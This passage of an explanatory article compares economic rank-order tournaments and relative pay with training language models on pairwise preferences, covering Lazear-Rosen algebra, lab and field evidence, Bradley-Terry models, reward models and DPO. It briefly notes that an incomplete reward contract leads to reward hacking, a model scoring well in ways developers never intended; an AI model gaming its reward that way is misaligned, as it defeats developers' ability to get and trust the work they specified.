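# Rank-order tournaments and relative performance evaluation as models of pairwise preference feedback

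## What are tournaments and relative pay, and how do they resemble training on comparisons?

In economics, a rank-order tournament is a reward scheme with prizes fixed in advance and awarded by rank. Whoever produces the most gets the largest prize, regardless of the margin. Tournaments are one form of relative performance evaluation, which covers any scheme in which one person's reward depends on how others performed. The literature on tournaments began with *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), which worked out when a firm might sensibly pay people for beating one another instead of for what they produce.

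Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a similar arrangement. They sample several responses to the same question from one model, have a judge compare them, and adjust the model to make the preferred ones more likely. Economists know a fair amount about how tournaments go wrong among people, and some of it may apply to models, though how much depends on what the two arrangements have in common.

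### Paying for work that nobody can watch

A sales manager may see each salesperson's monthly sales but not the effort behind them, such as how many calls the salesperson made or how carefully they prepared. Sales also depend on luck, because a large customer may go bankrupt or a competitor may open nearby. The manager cannot tell from a poor month's sales alone whether the salesperson was lazy or unlucky.

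Economists call this the hidden-action problem. The principal (here the manager) sets a reward in the hope of influencing the agent's unobserved choices, which are the hidden actions. An older name for the result is moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a plain-language account of cooperation between people and AI systems, describes it as the agent working less hard than they would on their own project.

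In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes the result of an agent's work as x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is a random term covering market conditions, measurement error and whatever else the agent does not control. The principal sees only x, so the payment s(x) can depend only on x. The agent gets u(s(x)) − c(e), the utility of the pay less the private cost of the effort, and the principal keeps x − s(x). Holmström warns that "effort" is a loose word here; the model also fits a lawyer serving a client or a doctor treating a patient.

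A flat salary gives the salesperson no reason to bear the cost c(e). Tying pay to sales provides a reason, but sales also depend on ε, so the salesperson's income varies with events such as other people's bankruptcies. The manager can avoid this problem in three special cases. If sales involve no randomness, the manager could pay a wage for reaching the right level of sales and nothing for falling short. If the salesperson is indifferent to risk, the manager could in effect rent out the job for a fixed fee and let the salesperson keep all the proceeds. If bad luck can reduce sales by only a limited amount, so that sales below some figure prove slacking, the manager could pay a fixed wage and severely punish any result below that figure. In all other cases, the manager has to trade off incentives against risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper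 to Holmström's prize, concludes that the more luck affects a performance measure, the less pay should depend on that measure.

### Piece rate, standard, tournament

Lazear and Rosen compare three ways of paying for results. A piece rate pays workers in proportion to their own measured output, such as 5 percent of sales. A fixed standard pays one sum below a threshold and a higher sum above it, such as $4,500 for sales below $95,000 and $6,500 for sales above. A tournament can use the same two sums, but the $6,500 goes to whichever of two workers sold more and the $4,500 goes to the other. The $2,000 difference is the prize spread.

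Suppose two salespeople sell $120,000 and $100,000 in a normal year, and a recession then takes $30,000 off both.

| Scheme | Pay in the normal year | Pay in the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $6,000 and $5,000 | $4,500 and $3,500 |
| Fixed standard | $6,500 and $6,500 | $4,500 and $4,500 |
| Tournament | $6,500 and $4,500 | $6,500 and $4,500 |

The recession is an example of common noise, random error that moves all contestants' measured results by the same amount. It cuts pay under the piece rate and the standard but not under the tournament, because it does not change who came first. The bankrupt customer is an example of individual noise, which is independent across contestants, and a tournament does not protect against it. The winner in the table would have earned the same $6,500 with a lead of one dollar, because tournament pay depends only on rank.

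When workers care only about their average pay and not about how much it varies, all three schemes can produce the same, efficient effort (the next section derives this for the tournament). The choice between them then depends on other factors, and the first that Lazear and Rosen consider is the cost of measurement. Ranking outputs requires less information than measuring them on a numerical scale, since any such measurement also ranks them. If ranking also costs less, the tournament is the better scheme. If output is easy to count, the piece rate avoids the need to compare workers. This is how they explain why salesmen typically earn piece rates while corporate executives compete for promotion. By the same reasoning, a pure tournament is poorly suited to the sales team above.

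In Lazear and Rosen's executive example, a chief executive's contribution has a natural scale, the profit of the whole firm, but no firm can practically try out every candidate in the job. It tests them in lower posts instead, and those tests yield little more than a ranking. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skill has hardly changed. They interpret the president's salary as a prize, and much of its effect is to motivate the people still competing for it.

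But the argument is conditional. A comparison requires someone to look at two results, and Gibbons and Murphy's review, *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, lists costly measurement of co-workers' output as one reason to avoid relative pay.

Some forms of relative pay take the margin of victory into account. The sales manager could pay each person according to the gap between his or her own sales and the team's average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of tying a manager's pay to the firm's share price relative to the share prices of similar firms, so that the manager isn't rewarded for a rising market. Both schemes apply what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, which holds that an additional signal is worth using in a contract if and only if it provides further information about what the agent did. A colleague's sales meet this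 condition when the same recession hits both territories, because they help the sales manager estimate ε, and a better estimate of ε makes x more informative about e.

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that competition among agents is useful only as a way to extract information. But people also value winning itself, which the theory leaves out. Sheremeta's review for IZA World of Labor, *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments*, describes a laboratory experiment in which more than 40 percent of participants spent costly effort to win a prize of zero dollars. This taste for winning matters when we apply findings about people to models.

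### Training a language model on comparisons

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could produce. Seen this way, the model under training goes by the name of policy. By the time comparisons enter, the policy has already learned to predict text and to imitate examples of good answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes what follows as a loop:

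1. The developers take a prompt of the kind the model ought to handle well.
2. They sample several responses to it from the policy.
3. A judge, human or machine, determines which responses are better.
4. An algorithm changes the model's parameters so that the better responses become more likely, and the loop starts again with the changed policy.

For a sense of what a single comparison looks like, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, take one from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One response consisted of the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred it. (Those two responses came from different models; in training they usually come from the same one.)

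People are too slow to judge every response in a long training run, so in the classic version of the method, developers collect human comparisons once and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any single response a numerical score. These scores replace the human judge in step 3.

Comparisons are useful because the quality of an answer is hard to put on a scale. Lambert and Liu et al. also both stress that telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one. Ranking can also be cheaper than measuring, as Lazear and Rosen argued for executives.

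Training on comparisons can also discard the margin. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early work recorded people's preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one response to strongly favoring the other, then reduced each answer to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA on its model of that name, shows the loop at its current scale. Each training step uses 128 prompts with 16 responses each. Comparing every pair of responses would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a ring and compared each only with its neighbors, which takes 16. The judge is also a language model. It reasons about the two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and rates the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The pair rating is used only to break ties.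 If both responses score 4 and the pair rating is 2, the first moves up to 5.5 and the second down to 2.5. A response's basic reward is its average score over its two comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a later model, describes comparing all pairs instead.

This is not strictly a tournament, because the scores themselves enter the reward, though training methods differ a good deal on whether they do. But NVIDIA's recipe includes a small tournament. The response with the shortest reasoning in its group of 16 earns a bonus of 0.5, provided its basic reward reaches the group's 80th percentile. The bonus is the same no matter how much shorter the winner's reasoning is.

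### What the two have in common, and what they do not

In both tournaments and training on comparisons, somebody wants good work but cannot specify exactly what it is or observe how it is produced, so they reward whatever looks better in a comparison. The standard models of both also make the probability of winning depend only on the difference between two values. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the probability that worker j beats worker k is G(μ_j − μ_k), where μ is a worker's average output and G is a rising function whose shape depends on luck. In the standard model of preference data, which Liu and colleagues set out, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r_1 − r_2), where r is a response's underlying quality and σ is a particular S-shaped function.

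*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also takes an economic view, treating the language model as the agent and the choice of its reward as the principal's problem. It credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with the idea that a reward model is a kind of contract. On that view, we should expect a contract that leaves things out to lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well in ways its developers never wanted.

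The differences are just as clear. Lazear and Rosen's two contestants are separate people who each bear the cost of their own effort, keep their own prize, and choose without consulting the other. The two "workers" in a training comparison are samples from one model, and the win and the loss both update the same parameters. Nobody is paid, since the reward is a number in an update rule, and the formula has no cost of effort unless the developers add one. NVIDIA had to add a rough equivalent, a penalty for length, because its judge saw only final answers and the reasoning before them grew rapidly longer during training. *Teaming Up with AI* maintains that AI systems have misaligned incentives much as workers do, but the causes it lists are goals that people failed to communicate and goals that contradict each other, not a dislike of work.

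Lazear and Rosen noted that tournaments resemble the paired comparisons, including round-robin and knockout designs, that statisticians had long used to find the best of several populations. They set that work aside because the populations were fixed and no reward could change what they produced. Training on comparisons falls between the statistician's problem and the economist's. The judge compares responses as the statistician compares populations, but each update changes the policy that produces the next responses. Because an algorithm makes that change, rather than a contestant who wants a prize, results about information should carry over more easily than results about motives.

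Five predictions follow from the economics, but they do not all rest on the same assumptions. The prediction about noise does not depend on anyone having motives. Comparing two responses to the same prompt should cancel whatever affects both equally, such as a judge's harshness about that topic, but it adds together the individual noise of both responses, while a separate score includes the noise of only one.

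Unfortunately, a flaw that both responses share should also drop out of the comparison, along with the common noise. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers may be wrong.

Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote that workers in their model cannot choose how much luck affects their output. If they could, a contest with one prize and many entrants should favor gambling, because a worker who finishes last, far behind the rest, is paid the same as one who finishes second.

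Gibbons and Murphy add that relative pay creates an incentive for sabotage, which means putting effort into lowering a rival's result instead of raising one's own. Sabotage requires a way to affect the rival's result, and it isn't obvious that one response can affect another when the two are written separately.

Finally, contestants can collude by all working less, which leaves their ranking, and therefore their pay, unchanged. Holmström warns that this can happen wherever people who work together compete for pay, while Lazear and Rosen assume that it doesn't. Samples from one model cannot confer, but they share every parameter. It is unclear whether this makes a joint reduction in effort more likely or means that there are no separate parties to collude.

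## How does a prize for the better result produce effort?

The economic predictions build on a small model in which two workers compete for two prizes. A few lines of algebra show why the workers exert effort and when they don't.

### One worker's decision

Worker j's output is again effort plus luck, q_j = μ_j + ε_j, and luck averages zero. Lazear and Rosen modeled a whole career, so their μ is the skill a worker builds up early in life, but the algebra is the same for a month's work. Effort costs the worker C(μ_j), and each additional unit costs more than the last. The rival, worker k, has the same cost function, and k's luck is an independent draw from the same distribution. The worker with the higher output receives W1 and the other receives W2.

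Worker j wins when μ_j + ε_j exceeds μ_k + ε_k. Put differently, j wins when j's lead in effort, μ_j − μ_k, exceeds the rival's lead in luck, ε_k − ε_j. Let G(x) be the probability that the rival's lead in luck is below x. Then j wins with probability G(μ_j − μ_k) and can expect a payoff of

W2 + (W1 − W2) × G(μ_j − μ_k) − C(μ_j).

The worker is sure of the loser's prize, has some chance of the prize spread on top, and bears the cost of effort either way. Working harder pays as long as it adds more to the second term than to the third. At the best choice the two balance:

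(W1 − W2) × g(μ_j − μ_k) = C′(μ_j).

Here C′ is the marginal cost of effort, and g is the density of the difference in luck, or the rate at which G rises. The rival faces the same problem. Lazear and Rosen look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts from which neither worker can gain by moving alone. Because the workers are identical, they choose the same effort, the gap between them is zero, and the condition becomes

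C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

The term g(0) measures how likely the two contestants are to have nearly equal luck. It matters because a little extra effort changes the result only when the contest would otherwise have been very close.

Suppose C(μ) = μ²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is μ. Each unit of output sells for 1, and luck follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The difference between two independent draws then has variance 2, and its density at zero is 1/(2σ√π) = 0.282, where σ is the standard deviation of one worker's luck. (The 1981 paper misprints this formula; Clemson University's lecture notes *Rank Order Tournaments* have the correct one.) A spread of 3.54 therefore produces an effort of 3.54 × 0.282 = 1.

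Suppose both workers exert effort of 1. If one of them raised it to 1.1, that worker's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 52.8 percent. With a spread of 3.54 between the prizes, this would add 0.100 to the worker's expected prize. The extra effort would cost 0.105, so the worker stays at 1.

Since the two efforts are equal, each worker wins with probability G(0), which is one half, and luck alone determines the winner. The efforts cancel out in the ranking, but both still increase the output that the firm sells.

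The prizes affect the condition only through their difference, so if the firm raises both by the same amount, effort does not change. The level of the prizes affects only whether a worker enters the contest.

### The firm's choice of prizes

If the firm instead pays a piece rate of r per unit, a risk-neutral worker, who cares only about average income, expects to net rμ − C(μ) and works until C′(μ) = r. Firms that compete for workers bid r up to V, the price at which a unit of output sells. The worker therefore stops where C′(μ) = V, which is efficient because the last bit of effort costs as much as the output it adds is worth. In the example, effort is 1, output is worth 1 on average, effort costs 0.5, and the worker is left with 0.5.

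Firms that run tournaments also compete for workers, so they too pay out everything they earn, and the average prize equals Vμ. A worker who wins half the time can expect Vμ − C(μ), the same as a piece-rate worker who makes the same effort. Workers prefer the prize spread that maximizes this amount, which again happens where C′(μ) = V. The two schemes therefore lead to the same effort, average output and average pay.

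Combining C′(μ) = V with the workers' condition gives a prize spread of V/g(0), which is 3.54 in the example. The prizes must average 1, so the winner gets 2.77 and the loser gets −0.77.

A negative prize means that the loser pays the firm. Lazear and Rosen interpret this as a fair bet. Each worker receives the average value of his or her output, 1, and stakes 1.77 in a pot that the winner takes. The bet makes them work because a worker who did nothing against a rival whose output averaged 1 would still win 24 percent of the time, but the expected payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.08.

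A firm could get more effort by widening the spread. At a spread of 5, effort rises to 1.41, but that effort costs each worker 0.99 and leaves them only 0.42. A competitor with a smaller spread would hire those workers away. In Clemson University's analysis, a single employer with no competitors chooses the same spread as competing firms would, but lowers both prizes until workers are only just willing to take part. In the example, that means taking 0.5 off each prize.

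The equivalence holds only on average. Two workers with the same expected output receive pay that differs by 3.54, so neither is likely to be paid what they actually produced.

Noise weakens the incentive, but the firm can make up for it by widening the spread between the prizes. If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 2, near ties become half as likely, and the old prizes produce an effort of only 0.5. Doubling the spread to 7.09 brings effort back to 1, but the loser then owes the firm 2.54. A question from Clemson University is how this could still work as the noise grows without limit. It works in the model because workers are risk-neutral, so they accept any bet that is fair on average, and they can apparently cover any loss. Real workers would object at much lower levels of noise.

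### Why a contest needs some luck

Lazear and Rosen point out in a footnote that the equilibrium exists only if chance plays a large enough part in the contest.

If the standard deviation in the same example is 0.25, near ties become so common that a spread of 0.89 is enough for efficient effort, with prizes of 1.44 and 0.56. If both workers choose an effort of 1, each can expect 0.50 net of effort. A worker who does nothing will almost certainly lose but still receive the loser's prize of 0.56, so each would rather make no effort.

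It isn't stable for both to quit either, because the best effort against an idle rival is 0.45, which wins most of the time. The best reply to 0.45 is 0.73, and further replies climb to 0.90 and then 0.97. Against 0.97 the best choice is to do almost nothing, and the cycle starts over. No pair of efforts is stable, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomization. In this example, the equilibrium disappears once the standard deviation falls below about 0.29.

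Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, summarize Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy's finding that with too little noise, some contestants drop out and total effort falls. For given prizes, total effort peaks at the smallest amount of noise that still keeps everyone in the contest.

### Workers who dislike risk

If workers are risk-averse, the two schemes are no longer equally good, because the tournament makes income riskier. In the original example, average income is the same under both schemes, but its variance is 1 under the piece rate and π (about 3.14) in the tournament, where a worker ends up 1.77 below the average half the time and 1.77 above it the other half.

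Firms respond by weakening the incentives in both schemes. They pay a piece rate below V and add a guaranteed sum, or they narrow the prize spread. Lazear and Rosen derive approximate formulas for the effort that results:

- piece rate: C′(μ) = V / (1 + s C″ σ²)
- tournament: C′(μ) = V / (1 + π s C″ σ²)

Here s measures how strongly the worker dislikes risk, and C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, which is 1 in the example. The only difference is the factor π, so for the same risk aversion and noise, effort falls about three times as much in a tournament, as long as the reductions are small.

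To illustrate, they take workers whose utility is proportional to the square root of income and who have some other income to fall back on, either 100 or 25. The poorer worker is four times as averse to risk. These are some of the efforts they calculate:

| Other income | Variance of luck | Effort under piece rate | Effort in tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.944 | 0.842 |
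| 25 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.942 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.809 | 0.574 |

Lazear and Rosen also compare a richer worker with a poorer one. They report that the richer worker prefers the tournament until the variance reaches about 3, while the poorer one prefers it only when the variance is below 0.2. They suggest from this that wealthier people may choose to enter contests.

However, these comparisons depend on differences in the fifth or sixth digit, and the piece-rate utilities are slightly wrong. For the richer worker at a variance of 1, the paper reports 5.01210 for the piece rate and 5.01230 for the tournament, but its own utility function and effort levels give 5.01242 for the piece rate. Every piece-rate figure is too low by a similar amount, less than 0.01 percent, and correcting them makes the piece rate better than the tournament in every row. This agrees with another of the paper's results, that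 the piece rate is better at every level of noise if a worker's aversion to risk doesn't vary with income, at least with normally distributed luck and quadratic costs.

In these examples, risk aversion alone is not a reason to choose a tournament. The tournament in the worked example triples the variance of earnings, although Clemson University teaches that tournaments generally lower it and so suit risk-averse workers. When noise is very high, the variance can be lower, but only after the firm has cut the prize spread so far that effort falls to about a third of the efficient level. The better reason to use tournaments with risk-averse workers is that they protect workers from common noise.

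### Which kind of noise lowers effort

Drugov and Ryvkin show that variance does not in general determine effort, even though doubling the standard deviation halved effort in the example.

With two contestants, g(0) equals the integral of f(x)², where f is the density of one worker's luck. This integral measures how often two independent draws land close together, wherever that is. Drugov and Ryvkin compare several distributions of luck between −1 and 1, in a contest with a single prize of 1 and a cost of e²/2 for effort e. In the triangular distribution, most draws are near zero. In their "absolute value" distribution, f(x) = |x|, most draws are near −1 or 1, so people tend to be either quite lucky or quite unlucky.

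| Distribution of luck | Variance | Effort with two contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Absolute value | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With two workers, the absolute value distribution produces the same effort as the triangular one, despite having three times the variance. Two workers who are both very lucky are still close to each other, so extra effort can change who wins. With four or more contestants, the absolute value distribution produces more effort than the triangular one. The winner of a large contest has to beat the luckiest of the others, so effort depends on how tightly the good draws cluster.

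Contestants exert less effort when the noise, or luck, in their results is more dispersed. Noise X is more dispersed than noise Y if the distance between any two percentiles, such as the 30th and the 60th, is at least as large under X as under Y, and larger for some pairs. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that X then leads to lower effort than Y for any number of contestants and any division of the prizes among the ranks, provided that an equilibrium exists. They also prove the converse, that if X always leads to lower effort than Y, X must be more dispersed.

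Multiplying all luck by the same factor stretches every one of those distances, which is why comparing variances works for normal noise, and probably why economists came to think in terms of variance. But many pairs of distributions can't be ranked this way. No two of the three in the table can be, because all three cover the same range. The theorem also requires identical contestants. If one is much more able than the other, extra noise can raise effort.

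The shape of the noise also determines how effort changes when more people enter. List, Van Soest and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* that, with fixed prizes and risk-neutral contestants, a larger field raises effort if good draws are more common than bad ones, lowers it if they are rarer, and makes no difference if luck is uniform. A newcomer reduces everyone's chance of being the luckiest, but also makes it less likely that luck alone will be enough to win. In their laboratory experiment, effort fell as groups grew when good draws were rare and did not fall when they were common. They then ran contests at a commercial fishing pond in the Netherlands, where good draws are rare because trout swim in schools and most anglers at any moment are in the wrong place. Effort fell there too as the number of competitors rose.

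### Students choosing numbers

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) report the classic laboratory test in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*. Instead of doing actual work, participants chose a number from 0 to 100 to stand for effort, and a table showed what each number would cost them. A random number was then added to each choice, and the participant with the higher total in each pair won the larger prize. This design lets the experimenters know the cost of effort exactly, so the theory predicts a specific number.

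*Tournaments and Piece Rates*, a seminar presentation on the study by Preuß, Schweda and Worch, reports that it involved 225 economics students at New York University in ten experiments, most of them lasting 12 rounds. If luck is uniformly distributed between −a and a, effort e costs e²/c, and the winner and loser receive prizes of M and m, the equilibrium condition predicts an effort of (M − m)c/(4a).

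By the last round, average effort in contests between equals was statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. It also stayed the same when the experimenters changed the parameters in ways that left the prediction unchanged, and it matched the average under a piece rate designed to produce the same effort. But individual choices varied widely, and the variance of effort in every tournament was more than three times the variance under the piece rate. With so much variation, failing to detect a difference from the prediction is fairly weak evidence that there was none.

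Some of the variation in effort seems to arise because contestants, unlike piece-rate workers, have to guess what an opponent will do as well as solve a maximization problem. Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval (2006), in *Effort Self-Selection and the Efficiency of Tournaments*, note that in the 1987 study effort varied less when students played against a machine with a known, fixed effort. Telling them what a human opponent had chosen in the past did not reduce the variation.

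Eriksson and colleagues ran a close copy of the design with 120 students in Lyon, over 20 rounds. The prizes were 96 and 45 points, effort cost e²/150, and luck ranged from −40 to 40, so the predicted effort in the tournament was 48. Under the piece rate, it was 39. In half the sessions, the experimenters assigned each student to the tournament or the piece rate, and in the other half, students chose between them each round.

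| | Predicted effort | Average effort | Variance of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate, assigned | 39 | 46.5 | 369 |
| Tournament, assigned | 48 | 53.3 | 652 |
| Piece rate, chosen | 39 | 50.5 | 228 |
| Tournament, chosen | 48 | 61.6 | 258 |

Average effort in the assigned tournaments was 53.3, not far above the predicted 48, and over the last four rounds it fell to the prediction. But individual contestants differed widely. Eriksson and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their behavior. Three groups, each with 30 percent of the contestants, averaged efforts of about 75, 60 and 41, while the remaining 10 percent averaged 8. None of the groups played the equilibrium strategy, so the theory predicted the mean roughly correctly but did not describe the typical contestant.

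Letting students choose their scheme removed most of the extra variance. The more risk-averse students tended to avoid the tournament, and contestants chose zero effort in only 7 of 564 decisions, compared with 45 of 600 without the choice. Workers in Lazear and Rosen's model also choose which firm to join, so this is arguably the fairer test of it. But choice also moved average effort further from the prediction, to 61.6. People who volunteer to compete may expect their opponents to compete hard too, or they may enjoy winning for its own sake.

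*Incentives and compensation schemes*, a more recent experimental paper, raises a different objection, that earlier experiments, including the 1987 one, typically set the pay schemes so that all had the same predicted effort. Schemes set this way cannot all be the best available for the same environment. Such an experiment can show whether people respond to a given tournament as predicted, but not whether a firm would do better with a tournament or a piece rate.

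### Golfers, chicken growers and paid workers

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know the cost of effort, so they need contests in which the prizes vary and the results are easy to measure. *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) used 39 tournaments from the 1984 US men's professional golf tour. The tournaments split their prize money in almost the same proportions, with 18 percent for first place and 10.8 percent for second, but the total ranged from about $200,000 to $800,000. A larger total therefore widened the gap in prize money between every pair of ranks.

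Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that an additional $100,000 in prize money was associated with a score 1.1 strokes lower over four rounds of golf, where lower is better, after adjusting for the difficulty of the course, the weather, the player's ability and the quality of the field. Almost all of the difference came in the last two rounds. They suggest that prizes help tired players keep concentrating.

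They also looked at the last round separately, where the incentive depends on a player's position. In a tournament with $400,000 in prizes, moving from third place to second was worth $16,000, and moving from 23rd to 22nd was worth $400. Among players whose earlier wins guaranteed them entry to the following year's tournaments, those with more to gain scored better. For most of their measures, a gain one standard deviation above the average went with 1.0 to 1.7 fewer strokes. This pattern did not hold for the other players, who were also playing to keep their place on the tour, so the prize money may not measure what was at stake for them.

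Ehrenberg and Bognanno's *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990) reports similar results for the 1987 European tour.

The golf evidence is less solid than its reputation suggests. Prize money varied only between tournaments, so the main result rests on 39 tournaments rather than thousands of scores. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno averaged the scores within each tournament, the estimated effect stayed the same but its t-statistic fell to about 1.9, which is borderline. The result for the last round depends on a statistical correction for the fact that a player's position after three rounds reflects how well he is playing that week. There are good reasons to make this correction, but many of the estimates change sign without it, so the result calls for some caution. Prize money was also not assigned at random, so the richer tournaments may have differed in ways that the adjustments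 missed.

A 1994 study by Knoeber and Thurman, described by Clemson University, tests the claim that effort depends only on the spread between prizes. It covered chicken farmers whom a processing company ranked against one another. For a time the company changed the base payment but kept the pay differences between ranks the same. The farmers' performance did not change, as the model predicts for people who have already decided to take part.

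Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) avoided the problem of unassigned prizes by running a field experiment in which they set the pay and let people decide how long to work. Adding a tournament prize raised work time and effort by more than 80 percent compared with offering no bonus, which strongly supports the idea that prizes produce effort. A tournament with a lower prize had a similar effect, although the equation C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0) implies that a smaller spread should produce less effort. Even with no bonus, most workers stayed past the minimum time.

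## Which training methods are tournaments in the strict sense?

A training method is a tournament in the strict sense if rank alone determines the reward. Most of the common training methods use comparisons but don't meet this condition, even though their usual formula for the probability of winning is a special case of Lazear and Rosen's.

### The formula for winning

The standard model of preference data, in which response 1 beats response 2 with probability σ(r_1 − r_2), is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Here r is a response's score and σ is the logistic function,

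σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what has to be true of human judges for the Bradley–Terry formula to hold. They assume that each response has a true score, and that a randomly chosen judge adds a personal bias to each of the two scores and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, then the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula.

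This is Lazear and Rosen's contest with different labels. The score corresponds to a worker's effort μ, the bias to luck, and σ to the function G. If the biases are normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which matches the worked example with normal luck. The formula is the same if the randomness is in the contestants' performance, as Lazear and Rosen assume, and the judge makes no errors. One therefore cannot tell from wins and losses alone whether the randomness came from the judge or the contestants.

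The density of the logistic curve is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so g(0) is 1/4. In the standard example, this makes the prize spread V/g(0) equal to 4, compared with 3.54 under normal luck, and the prizes are 3 and −1. Standard Gumbel luck has a larger variance, about 1.64, but normal luck with the same variance would require a spread of 4.55. The shape of the noise matters as well as its variance, as Drugov and Ryvkin proved.

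The formula also appears in a separate branch of economics. Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of rent-seeking describes parties who spend resources to win something valuable, such as a political favor. A party that spends x_1 against a rival's x_2 wins with probability

x_1^ρ / (x_1^ρ + x_2^ρ),

where ρ, the discriminatory power of the contest, measures how strongly spending affects the result. At ρ = 1, a party that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times out of three. The same probability can be written as σ(ρ log x_1 − ρ log x_2), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with ρ log x as the score. Drugov and Ryvkin accordingly treat Tullock's contest as a Lazear–Rosen tournament with Gumbel noise. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with two players. For longer rankings, Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, give the Plackett–Luce model,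 which fills first place with a probability proportional to exp(r), then second place from those who remain, and so on.

All of these models describe a contestant by a single number, which restricts the results they allow. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A has to beat C 78 percent of the time. Cycles are also impossible, so no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of a group of people who collectively prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for richer models.

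The equivalence covers only the probability of winning, though. Whether a method is a tournament depends on what the winner gets.

### Reward models: a contest to measure, a piece rate to pay

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to comparisons that people have made. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write this step as choosing the scores r that maximize the average of

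log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that a person chose and y⁻ the one that the person rejected. The scores that come out are those that make the observed wins most likely. *IRPM* (2026), a paper on reward models, describes this as still a common way to train them.

The developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy π to maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for diverging from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses, and β is the weight on that divergence.

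Only the first step is a contest. In the second, a response that scores three points more earns three points more, whatever the other responses score, so this is a piece rate. A football club would do much the same if it used trial matches to work out what speed and stamina are worth, then paid players for those qualities without holding any more matches. The reward model has to generalize in this way because comparisons are so sparse. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one, which Sun and colleagues contrast with a public ranking of 130 chatbots that averaged more than 26,000 matches each.

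Comparisons still determine the unit of reward. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley–Terry model, maximizing the average score is the same as maximizing the average log-odds of winning. The log-odds of beating an opponent with score r_0 are r − r_0, and the policy cannot affect r_0, so the opponent doesn't change which policy is best. Raising the chance of winning from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.40 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50 to 59 percent adds only 0.36. In a tournament, both improvements would be worth the same nine percentage points.

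The two kinds of reward can still lead to the same behavior. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no penalty for drift, every objective that rises with the probability of winning has the same solution, which is to always give the best response. With a penalty, the solutions differ. The no-penalty result resembles Lazear and Rosen's finding that piece rates and tournaments produce equal effort from risk-neutral workers, although the reasons are different.

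The penalty also makes the size of the reward scores matter, not just their order. Doubling every score in the training objective above leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect as halving β, so the policy ends up further from where it began. The claim by Sun and colleagues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order therefore holds for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for training with this objective.

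### Direct preference optimization: contests already decided

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from the known solution to the objective above,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, Z appears in both scores and cancels. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends only on the policy, and the developers can fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons by minimizing the average of

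−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]).

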